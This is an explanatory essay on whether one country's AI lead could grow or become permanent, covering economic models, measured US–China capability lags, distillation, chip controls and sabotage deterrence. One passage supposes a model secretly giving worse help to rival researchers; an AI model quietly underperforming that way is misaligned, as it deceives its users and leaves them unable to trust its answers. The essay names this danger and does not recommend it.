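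Laboratories could learn a lot by randomly giving some teams more chips and others more researchers, then comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive. They suggest using AI in place of the extra researchers or, more cheaply still, asking research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

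## How a lead grows or shrinks between two countries

Even if automated AI research keeps accelerating, the gap between two countries can grow or shrink, depending on how much the follower learns from the leader and whether being ahead helps the leader go faster.

### Time lag and capability ratio

Suppose a follower goes through the same stages as the leader, six months later. If AI capability doubles every six months, the leader's systems are always twice as capable as the follower's. If progress speeds up until capability doubles every month, the leader doubles its capability six times in six months, so its systems become 64 times as capable as the follower's, even though the follower is still only six months behind.

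If the leader then reaches a ceiling, the follower keeps doubling until it gets there too, and the gap disappears within six months.

| Leader's progress | Months until the follower reaches the leader's present level | Capability ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every six months | 6 | 2 |
| Doubling every month | 6 | 64 |
| Three months after reaching a ceiling | 3 | 8 |
| Six months after reaching a ceiling | 0 | 1 |

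A six-month lag can therefore matter a little or a lot, depending on how fast progress is, and the biggest advantage lasts only while progress stays fast. Kokotajlo (2019) relied on this difference to argue that a short lead could become decisive. He later wrote, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, that one of the essay's key arguments was "importantly flawed", and offered an improved version.

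A large lead in AI capability doesn't imply an equally large lead in industrial capacity. If 64 times the capability means the leader can run 64 times as many AI engineers on the same chips, it has a huge advantage in designing ships, but it doesn't have 64 times as many shipyards.

### A follower that learns from the leader

Real followers don't have to repeat all of the leader's work, because they can copy some of it. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, splits a follower's progress into its own research and diffusion, which closes a fixed fraction of the gap each month. If the leader and the follower's own research both move at steady speeds, and the leader's is higher, the gap settles at a fixed size:

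gap = (leader's speed − speed of the follower's own research) / fraction of the gap closed each month

Suppose the leader gains 5 points a month on some scale of capability, the follower's own research adds 1 point a month, and diffusion closes 10% of the gap each month. The gap settles at 40 points, because the follower then gains 4 points a month from diffusion and 1 from its own research, which matches the leader's 5. If the leader doubles its speed to 10 points a month, the gap grows until it levels off at 90 points.

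Measured in months, the lag has hardly changed. The leader covers 40 points in eight months at its old speed and 90 points in nine months at its new speed. However high the leader's steady speed, the lag in this example can't settle above ten months unless diffusion slows down.

Gan uses a third measure of a lead, catch-up time, which is how long the leader could stop and still be ahead. In his main scenario, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because the follower has less left to copy as the gap closes and has to rely on its own slower research. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months.

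So two followers with the same time lag can be very different rivals. One that depends on copying would struggle if the leader stopped or kept its work secret, while one with strong research of its own would soon overtake a leader that paused. Gan's figures are illustrative. He took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and calculated from them that copying supplied 81% of the follower's initial progress.

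The leader can also benefit by learning from those behind it. In Burtsev's model, the reproduction number for AI research can rise above 1 when laboratories share improvements. He simulated three ways of organising that research. When laboratories kept their work mostly to themselves, the one with the strongest feedback gradually pulled away, and the first laboratory took about six years to get from AGI to superintelligence. When they shared a lot, this took less than three years, even though Burtsev assumed less research effort. He chose the inputs to show how the mechanisms differ, so the exact durations mean little, but the simulations illustrate how secrecy can protect a lead while slowing the leader down.

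### RAND's model of a lead that feeds itself

In the steady-speed example, the leader gains nothing from being ahead. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), examines the case where being ahead helps the leader. It defines a decisive economic advantage as one where economic feedback keeps widening a lead until no policy open to the follower could restore the balance in time. Unlike Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, the term covers only the difference in resources, not what the leader does with them.

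His model has a leader and a follower, which can be countries or blocs, and three gaps between them:

- the technology gap, or how much better the leader's AI is
- the deployment gap, or how much more widely the leader's economy uses AI
- the hardware gap, or how much more capacity the leader has to run AI, including chips, data centres and energy

Sytsma measures each gap as the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two countries. A gap of 0 means they are equal, 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much. Each doubling of the gap squares the ratio, so a twofold lead becomes fourfold and then 16-fold.

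The leader begins with a head start in all three. Once that has faded, the gaps change like this:

growth of the technology gap = λx × technology gap + β × deployment gap

growth of the deployment gap = ρ × technology gap + λz × deployment gap − τ × hardware shortfall

growth of the hardware gap = μ × income gap + λh × hardware gap

The leader has a hardware shortfall when its deployment gap is larger than its hardware gap, which means it wants to use more AI than it can run. It then learns only from the AI it runs, so the hardware gap replaces the deployment gap in the first equation. The income gap depends on technology, the AI in use and ordinary capital such as factories. The letters are Sytsma's, and his β and λs stand for different quantities than in the single-developer model.

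| Symbol | Meaning | Range he simulated | Basis for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| λx | How the technology gap changes by itself: negative if copying shrinks it, positive if better AI helps the leader build still better AI | −0.30 to 0.50 | Studies of how quickly research becomes obsolete, and estimates for automated AI research |
| λz | How quickly the deployment gap shrinks by itself | −0.36 to −0.09 | The spread of smartphones |
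| λh | How quickly the hardware gap shrinks by itself | −0.37 to −0.10 | Building times for chip factories and data centres |
| β | How much experience from using AI improves it | 0 to 1 | No data |
| ρ | How much better technology increases the use of AI | 0 to 1 | No data |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortfall holds back use | 0.1 to 0.9 | No data |
| μ | How much of a lead in income goes into hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 | Present cloud spending at the low end, wartime mobilisation at the high end |

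If λx is −0.14 and nothing else affects the technology gap, the gap halves in about five years.

### When the gaps close

When the leader has enough hardware, the gaps close only if both of these conditions hold:

λx + λz < 0

λx × λz > β × ρ

The first means that, taken together, the two gaps tend to shrink by themselves. The second compares that tendency with a feedback loop, in which better technology leads to wider use (ρ) and wider use to better technology (β). If the loop is stronger than the tendency to shrink, the lead grows even when λx is negative. A leader could therefore extend its lead without any recursive self-improvement, because it learned from its many users how to make better AI.

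When hardware is short, a different loop matters. A richer country buys more hardware, runs more AI, learns from it and becomes richer still. The conditions become:

λx + λh + μ < 0

λx × (λh + μ) > β × μ

Sytsma illustrates the model with four cases, all with the same six-month head start. In the "scaling wall" case, AI progress stalls and advantages fade fast. The "development flywheel" combines rapid copying with very strong learning from use. In the "intelligence explosion", λx is positive, and the "stable gap" has moderate values throughout. The table applies the second condition of each pair. Every case that meets this condition also meets the other, so the gaps close if the first number is larger.

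| Case | Enough hardware: λx × λz against β × ρ | Too little hardware: λx × (λh + μ) against β × μ |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.0625 against 0.005: closes | 0.06 against 0.0005: closes |
| Stable gap | 0.0225 against 0.08: grows | 0.015 against 0.01: closes |
| Development flywheel | 0.04 against 0.81: grows | 0.02 against 0.09: grows |
| Intelligence explosion | −0.01 against 0.01: grows | 0.005 against 0.015: grows |

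The flywheel fails the first test by a factor of about 20. Copying alone would halve the leader's technology gap every three and a half years, but learning from use widens the gap faster than copying narrows it. With enough hardware, the logarithmic gaps would double about once a year. A hardware shortage would slow this to about once every four and a half years.

The "stable gap" is stable only because hardware is scarce. Under a shortage, the gaps shrink so slowly, halving in roughly 30 years, that they look constant over the 20 years Sytsma simulates. They would grow if the leader had enough hardware relative to its rival, meaning a hardware advantage at least as large as its advantage in using AI. A leader could meet that condition by keeping chips from its rival, which gives some support to Anthropic's case for export controls.

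### What happened in 4,000 simulations

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen parameters. He varied the length of the head start and whether investment responded quickly or slowly to differences in productivity.

| Head start | Gaps close (fast / slow investment) | Hundredfold income gap within 20 years (fast / slow) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% / 23.6% | 45.8% / 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% / 22.2% | 52.8% / 44.8% |
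| 12 months | 20.6% / 20.0% | 56.6% / 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% / 20.2% | 62.0% / 58.4% |

The gaps closed in only 20% to 24% of runs. A longer head start barely changed that share, but it made extreme outcomes more common, with 39% to 62% of runs reaching a hundredfold income gap. In the remaining runs, the lead grew so slowly that after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30% richer.

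If two countries start with equal economies, the leader's would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's to become a hundred times larger in 20 years. If the leader then spent a tenth of its output on AI hardware, it would spend ten times the follower's entire output each year.

In 96% of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, λx was positive, which Sytsma labels an intelligence explosion. This label requires much less than the term usually does, only that a technology gap feed its own growth. The other 82 runs reached that gap without a positive λx, 80 of them through the loop in which income buys hardware. Only two relied on the flywheel alone, because a leader that keeps expanding its use of AI usually runs short of hardware. Sytsma's shorter summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time to a hundredfold gap of about ten years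 with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it.

He also tested whether the follower could change the outcome by acting once the leader was five times as rich. A strong "denial" policy, which slowed the leader's research and limited its hardware, prevented 92.8% of the hundredfold gaps that didn't involve self-reinforcing technology. It prevented only 11.5% of those that did, and delayed the rest by little more than a year. A strong "containment" policy, which mainly limited how widely the leader's AI spread, prevented 19.3% of the gaps without self-reinforcing technology and 0.8% of those with it.

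The contrast depends partly on how strong Sytsma made the policies. λx could be as high as 0.5, and strong denial lowered it by only 0.06, so technology usually kept reinforcing itself. A policy that cut λx by 0.3 would have done much better, though nobody knows what such a policy would be. Acting earlier also helped. The closest real policies, American controls on chip exports, are imposed by the country that is ahead, whereas Sytsma's follower uses such policies to catch up.

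### Why these shares are not probabilities

The percentages describe the ranges Sytsma chose. He drew β and ρ evenly from 0 to 1 because there were no data on either, and he says the results aren't forecasts. If the true values are both near 0.1, the flywheel is about 80 times weaker than in his flywheel case.

The range for λx matters even more. Five-eighths of it is positive, and within his ranges every run with a positive λx diverges, regardless of the other values. His choice of range therefore guaranteed that more than 60% of the runs would diverge. In the rest, where copying reduced the technology gap, the gaps closed more than half the time, and only about one run in 18 reached a hundredfold gap. The model is good evidence that a lead could in theory grow without self-improvement, but it also suggests that such a lead would rarely become extreme within 20 years.

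The top of that range has a problem too. Sytsma starts from an estimate that software improves by 1.4 logarithmic units a year and assumes that automated research would make this four times as fast. He then assumes that half of the improvement matters and that a quarter of the extra speed survives copying, which gives about 0.5. This is the amount the technology gap would grow each year if only the leader had automated its research, but the model uses it as the rate at which the gap grows in proportion to its size. The two give the same growth only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. This matters because a constant push, like the leader's steady speed in Gan's formula, can lead to a gap that levels off, while a gap that grows in proportion to its size does not level off.

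The result that a lead can grow without limit also depends on the assumption that copying grows only in proportion to the gap. But a country far behind may have more to copy and more reason to try. Sytsma acknowledges that if catch-up strengthened as the gap widened, fewer runs would diverge, and those that did would end in a very large but finite gap.

The size at which the lead stops changing depends on how strongly copying narrows it. Suppose the gap is the natural logarithm of how many times as advanced the leader is as the follower. If self-reinforcement adds 10% of the gap each year and copying removes 2% of the gap's square, the two effects balance at a gap of 5, where the leader is about 150 times as advanced. If copying removes 5% of the square, they balance at a gap of 2, where the leader is only about seven times as advanced.

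There is a little evidence on how AI developers catch up. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) compares each developer's new models with its previous ones and with those of its rivals. Developers improved more in the abilities where they lagged. But after accounting for how weak a developer's previous model was, having a stronger rival made no detectable difference. The developers therefore seem to have been making easy improvements of their own more than copying rivals, and a leader couldn't prevent that by keeping secrets. Some of the improvement may also be chance, since an unusually weak result tends to be followed by a more typical one. The data cover companies and individual abilities, so they are only weak evidence about whole countries.

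Sytsma leaves out much else that could change the result. He assumes that there are only two sides, with no alliances or third countries, and that AI can replace human workers completely and stays under its owner's control. He shows that the first side can still pull away if AI replaces people only imperfectly, but the timing would change.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Tom Davidson's 2025 essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler argument. Economies today grow roughly exponentially, so a country eight times as large as another stays eight times as large if both grow at the same rate. Davidson thinks AGI could change this, because a country could turn its output into more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output. Growth would then speed up as an economy got bigger, so the biggest economy would grow fastest. He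 notes that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth that much.

In his example, the ratio between two economies grows even though the time lag between them stays fixed. If one economy is 50% larger than another and both grow at 3% a year, the larger is about 14 years ahead. If both then follow the same accelerating path until output doubles every two years, the leader is still 14 years ahead. But output now doubles seven times in 14 years, so the leader's economy is 128 times as large and produces more than 99% of their combined output. Sytsma's model tracks only the ratio, so a follower could fall very far behind in it while its lag in years stayed the same.

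Davidson then considers what could stop this, starting with trade. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, and if the countries producing the other three-quarters traded with one another, they would be the larger economy and would outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. Davidson notes that the United States and its allies already have slightly more than half. He also thinks AGI could raise the United States above half on its own, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, and a similar rise relative to everyone else would give the United States about 70%.

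That comparison is weak. Britain's share rose from 1% to 8% over four centuries, and multiplying a tiny share by eight is much easier than going from a quarter of the world total to most of it. The case for a bloc is stronger because it doesn't depend on the comparison, but the allies would have to stay together while the stakes rose. Davidson worries that they might not, because if 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. He thinks a shared ideology or binding commitments might hold a bloc together.

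No country is self-sufficient. Making advanced chips takes specialised firms in many countries, including the Dutch company ASML, whose machines print the circuits. Davidson imagines that cutting off trade might temporarily reduce everyone's output to a third of its previous level. He doesn't consider dependence on trade a decisive objection, because a country that expected its economy to double every year could recover quickly. It could also reduce its trade with the others gradually.

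The objection Davidson finds most convincing is that the leading country's technology would spread to other countries. An American company with AGI would want to sell its services to German manufacturers, who have the factories and workers it lacks. Its AI would show them how to make better robots, but those robots would be in Germany, where the government could tax the profits and other firms could study the designs. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that made American companies richer. Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is an American-led bloc that extends its chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries.

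Kokotajlo thinks diffusion would be much weaker. In the comments on Davidson's essay, he objected that people would keep copying at a human pace. Davidson replied that the followers would have AI too, and that copying a finished product should be easier than inventing it. Kokotajlo accepted that countries with similar AI could speed up their copying almost as much as the leader sped up its research, but he expected the follower's AI to be far worse. In *AI 2027*, a scenario he helped write, a project six months behind does research at roughly a hundredth of the leader's speed at the height of the explosion.

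Davidson and Kokotajlo largely agreed about the time lag but disagreed about how long the huge ratio would last. Davidson conceded that copying might be too slow during a software explosion like the one in *AI 2027*. But he thought that once software reached its limits, the follower would soon have AI about as good as the leader's, and could catch up if robots and factories still had years of rapid growth ahead. Kokotajlo expected the software and industrial explosions to overlap, so the leader would already control more than half of the productive economy by then. How long the ratio would last depends on how quickly machines could build more machines, and Davidson was unsure that their number would double in under three months so early on.

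A company would face an even tighter deadline. Davidson imagines a company with the only frontier AI and $1 trillion of robots and factories, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion of productive capital. If a rival would catch up in nine months, the company's robots and factories would have to double every month, reaching $512 trillion, to overtake the rest of the world in time. He considers this possible but unlikely.

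Even a country that outgrew the others might not stay ahead, because its growth would eventually reach the limits of technology and the others would catch up. Davidson suggests that one way to stay ahead is to claim new resources while the lead lasts. Far more energy is available in space than on the earth, which receives less than a billionth of the sun's output. A country with 90% of the world economy might claim 90% of the energy available in space, and would still have it after its rivals had matched its technology.

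## How quickly followers have caught up so far

Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree about how fast countries would copy each other after AGI. Since mid-2024, most estimates have put Chinese laboratories three to eight months behind American ones, and the lag has not clearly grown or shrunk.

### The measured gap

Epoch AI compares American and Chinese models on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. To measure China's lag on each day since 2023, it takes the best Chinese score so far and counts back to the last day when the best American score was no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag averaged seven months up to December 2025 and ranged from four to 14 months. The longest lag followed the release of OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023, which no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024. In December 2025, the best Chinese models scored slightly below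 OpenAI's o3, released that April, which put China about eight months behind.

Epoch AI also tracks open-weight models, which anyone can download. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the best open-weight models an average of three months behind the best closed ones. For the first months of 2026, it put the average at four months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a wider gap. In April, it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, including two with unpublished questions, and used the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. In July, CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a six-month-old American model overall and a four-month-old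 one in cybersecurity.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, covers only cybersecurity. It puts the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's running list of findings, *Open-weight models*, gives an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3.

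The most recent estimate of catch-up time is Raschka's 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. He calculated it using benchmark scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to December 2025 | Chinese and American models | 7 on average |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open-weight and closed models | 3 on average |
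| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | 4 on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models | 6 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models in cybersecurity | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models in cybersecurity | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | 3 |

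Sources disagree on whether the United States is extending its lead over China. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that CAISI's May 2026 chart showed the United States pulling away, while independent measurements showed a roughly constant gap. The article suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda. But CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, which limits how far it could have skewed them. Its figure for the gap was also lower in July than in May.

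Some of the movement in the gap only reflects when models are released. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* describes a cycle in which a leader jumps ahead, then others reverse-engineer the advance and narrow the gap. For example, DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024. scaling01 (2026) likewise warns in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the answer depends on uneven release dates and on how one defines the gap.

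The length of the lag depends a lot on how it is defined. The four-month lag of early 2026 was equal to 8 points on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI says the frontier had been rising by 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points would take almost seven months. It compares the 8 points to the difference between GPT-5, from August 2025, and GPT-5.5, which CAISI had tested by May 2026. So Epoch AI's estimate of four months and CAISI's of eight may correspond to much the same gap in capability.

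Percentages are even harder to interpret. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that Chinese models scored 6% lower than American ones on top benchmarks in June 2026, compared with 10% to 15% lower over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the difference at about 3%.

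Scores bunch together when a test becomes too easy, even if the follower is not catching up. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100% on one set of mathematics problems, but they scored 44% and 78% on an unpublished test of rewriting programs in other languages. Over all nine benchmarks, CAISI's ability scores imply that GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of solving a given task, so it would solve about 93% of tasks on which DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance.

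### What the figures miss

Developers can make a follower look closer to the leader than it is by choosing which benchmarks to report. On the tests that DeepSeek itself reported, V4 Pro matched American models that were only two months old, rather than eight.

When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that America's lead might have collapsed. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that on Moonshot's own benchmarks, K3 generally beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 but not Claude Fable 5, released only the month before. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks.

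A week later, British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test simulated a break-in to a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. A second test involved 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. The best American models took full control in 20 cases on average, and K3 did so in none. The testers used few benchmarks and call the results preliminary, but K3 was clearly further behind at difficult attacks than its general scores implied.

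Comparing open-weight models with closed ones is also an imperfect way to compare China with the United States, because Chinese companies keep some models closed, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, and American companies release some open ones. This made little difference in late 2025, because Qwen3-Max scored almost exactly the same on Epoch AI's index as the best open Chinese models. It could matter more if Chinese companies stop releasing the weights of their best models.

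These estimates leave out models that outsiders cannot test. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies held models far more powerful than their public ones. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too. If American companies wait longer before releasing a model, perhaps for safety reasons, the gap between public models shrinks even though Chinese companies are no closer to the best American models.

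### Ideas and people

Chinese laboratories have kept up with far less compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Anson Ho, estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined. Ho argues that a method of saving compute helps a follower catch up only if it helps the follower more than the leader.

Published research passes this test only weakly. A follower can read about a discovery instead of repeating the work behind it, and sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough. A small academic team came close to reproducing DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 within seven months, with little public information. Several laboratories built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, some with much less compute. Epoch AI roughly estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with a tenth of the compute OpenAI used for o1.

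Chinese laboratories also learn from each other. Luong (2026) argues in *Two Loops* that publishing their code and weights has kept them close to the frontier despite their shortage of compute. By March 2026, developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on the sharing site Hugging Face.

American companies can read the same papers and download the same models as their Chinese competitors. Even a follower that understood a new model on the day of its release might need three months to train its own, and the leader would keep improving its models in the meantime. Z.ai and MiniMax still use much more compute on experiments than on training their final models, so they evidently don't learn most of what they need by copying others.

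Researchers who change employers take unpublished ideas with them, but the flow of staff probably favours the United States. Ho estimates that a junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. A single engineer who returned to China could still pass on a valuable method, and nobody has measured how often that happens.

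### Distillation

Ho finds distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, the most convincing explanation of how laboratories with little compute keep up. It helps followers much more than leaders because the stronger model's owner has already paid for the discoveries.

DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen models on the output of its R1 model. The version with 7 billion parameters scored 93% on a set of mathematics problems, close to R1's 97%, but only 49% on graduate-level science questions, where R1 scored 72%.

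Ho's best guess is that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs several-fold across a broad range of abilities. That would close much, but not all, of a tenfold gap. Distillation also doesn't require much data. About 4 billion tokens, the fragments of text that models process, are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

The MiniMax figure comes from Anthropic's accusation that MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot were distilling Claude. Anthropic competes with all three, but the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reached a similar view in November, concluding that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The committee added that American firms were helping to supply the data.

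Distillation plausibly explains much of followers' progress, but not all of it. To reason well over long tasks, a model usually has to learn by trial and error, which takes the follower's own compute and engineering. This may be why K3 was weak at the hardest attacks, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests. Followers that rely on distillation may also do better on popular benchmarks than in general use.

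### Theft

Theft is the hardest route to measure, because successful thieves keep quiet and victims may never notice. In one of the known trade-secret cases, American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, in March 2024 with copying hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with two Chinese companies.

Stealing the weights of a finished model would help a follower much more, because the thief could run the leader's model immediately without training anything. A steady lag of several months therefore suggests that Chinese companies haven't been releasing stolen copies of the best American models. It doesn't rule out a government secretly using stolen weights, or the theft of smaller discoveries that help a follower keep pace.

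### Chips, smuggling and rented compute

The United States has most of the world's AI compute. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the compute that companies have installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts the share owned by Chinese companies at just over 5% at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips, and the share owned by five American companies at over 70%.

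Smuggling has made up part of the difference. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought China chips with the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power in China. Some of the smuggling appears to go through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China.

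The United States has loosened its chip export controls as well as tightened them. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China, and in January the government began considering licences case by case. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that the rule could allow sales of up to a million chips. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so a million of them would increase the computing power China had by roughly half. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, calculates that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

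China can't soon replace Nvidia's chips with its own. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei by 2028, and to get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte. Huawei would therefore produce about 1% as much AI compute as Nvidia unless it could buy foreign memory. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with 7% of the capacity of the largest American one.

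Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad, which American rules generally permitted until late 2026. A rule that took effect on November 19 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Business Times article from the same month, reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. The article relied on unnamed sources, and a company that wants looser rules has a reason to stress the harm.

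If Moonshot now releases a model every six months, and each is three months behind American models when it comes out, its lag reaches nine months just before the next release and averages six. This assumes that American models keep improving steadily. With one release a year, its lag would range from three to 15 months and average nine. China's overall lag would grow less because other Chinese companies release models in between, although the rule affects them too. Raschka made his estimate two weeks after the rule took effect, so it can't be used to judge whether the rule works.

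Ho thinks the gap in capabilities has held steady because the gap in compute has too. If so, a larger gap in compute should eventually lengthen the lag, as Anthropic assumes in its 2028 scenarios. Chinese firms' lower revenue could also lengthen the lag, because compute is expensive. Epoch AI estimates that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, and that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. But US export controls on chips have been in place since 2022, and in that time the lag has shrunk and then held steady.

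### Keeping rivals away from the best models

Leaders can also restrict who uses their models and how. Rules against distillation are meant to stop rivals from copying a model's abilities. In June 2026, Anthropic announced limits on Claude Fable 5 that would have kept rivals from using the model as a researcher, but then dropped them.

Such limits are hard to apply because an academic studying how language models learn may ask for the same code as an engineer at a rival company. If the model secretly gives worse help, neither can trust its answers. A rival can also open accounts under other names.

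Keeping the best model inside the company would work better, because rivals would have nothing new to distil. Axios reported in November that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating this for safety reasons. But a company that stops selling its best model gives up income it needs for chips. Competitors at home might then sell something nearly as good, and Chinese companies could distil that instead.

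### Would the same lag persist if AI did the research?

People did most of the research during the years these estimates cover, but the record does include one clear acceleration. Since the first reasoning models in September 2024, the frontier on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason at length. Chinese laboratories sped up too. This supports Davidson's view that when the leader progresses faster, followers needn't take longer to catch up.

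But reasoning was an idea that followers could copy and run on the chips they had. A leader with automated researchers would gain speed by running huge numbers of them, and a follower with a tenth of the compute could run far fewer, even if it knew how the leader's system worked. Ho expects this could widen the gap in capabilities even if the gap in compute stayed the same. In April 2026 he thought the effect was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive.

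Some of the delay in copying may also be hard to remove. If a follower still needed three months for a training run, the leader would gain 3.5 points on Epoch AI's index during those months at the current pace. At five times that pace, it would gain 17.5 points, which is more than a year of recent progress.

The second half of 2026 is a first, weak test of whether automated research is widening the American lead. METR estimated an AI-driven speedup at Anthropic, but Raschka still found a public lag of about three months in December. If automated research were already putting American companies out of reach, one might expect a longer lag by then.

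Followers distil the models that leaders release, so they may be able to stay three months behind the best public models while falling further behind the ones leaders keep private. Outsiders could check this only by comparing the models that American and Chinese laboratories use internally for their own research.

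## Whether rivals could stop a leader and whether a lead could be permanent

A technological lead doesn't last forever by itself, because followers can catch up once the leader reaches the limits of what is physically possible. To stay ahead indefinitely, a country would have to use its lead to stop its rivals from catching up or to take resources they could never win back. It would have to do this without provoking them into attacking. It would also need to keep control of its AI, and its institutions would have to keep the same aims throughout.

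### The threat of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, who also led the work on the Hendrycks score, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt and the AI executive Alexandr Wang. They argue that a country that saw a rival about to gain sole control of superintelligence would sabotage the project rather than wait. If every great power understands this, none can count on finishing such a project. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the prospect of retaliation that discourages nuclear powers from attacking each other.

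Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is only loosely analogous to nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation, whereas MAIM means attacking a rival's AI project before it is finished, as Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. MAIM doesn't require the victim to know who attacked, because a government that expects somebody to wreck its project has a reason not to start it.

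An attacker could start with small attacks and escalate if the rival carried on. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* lists possible steps, from cyberattacks on training runs and covert damage to data centres, through assassinations of researchers and missile strikes, to nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere that would destroy electronics across a continent. Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are currently easy targets because large data centres give off too much heat to hide easily underground, most laboratories have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

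Critics doubt that sabotage could do more than delay a determined country. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that a laboratory can recover from a corrupted training run by returning to an earlier saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. In role-playing exercises about an AI race, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other, which slowed both projects but did not stop them.

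Even destroying the chips might not set a leader back for long. Suppose a country's stock of AI chips grows 2.5-fold a year and missiles destroy 90% of it. If new chips keep arriving on schedule, the country will have as many as before the attack in a little over eight months. An attacker could do more lasting damage by hitting the factories that make the chips, but most of the advanced factories are in Taiwan, so attacking them would start a much wider conflict.

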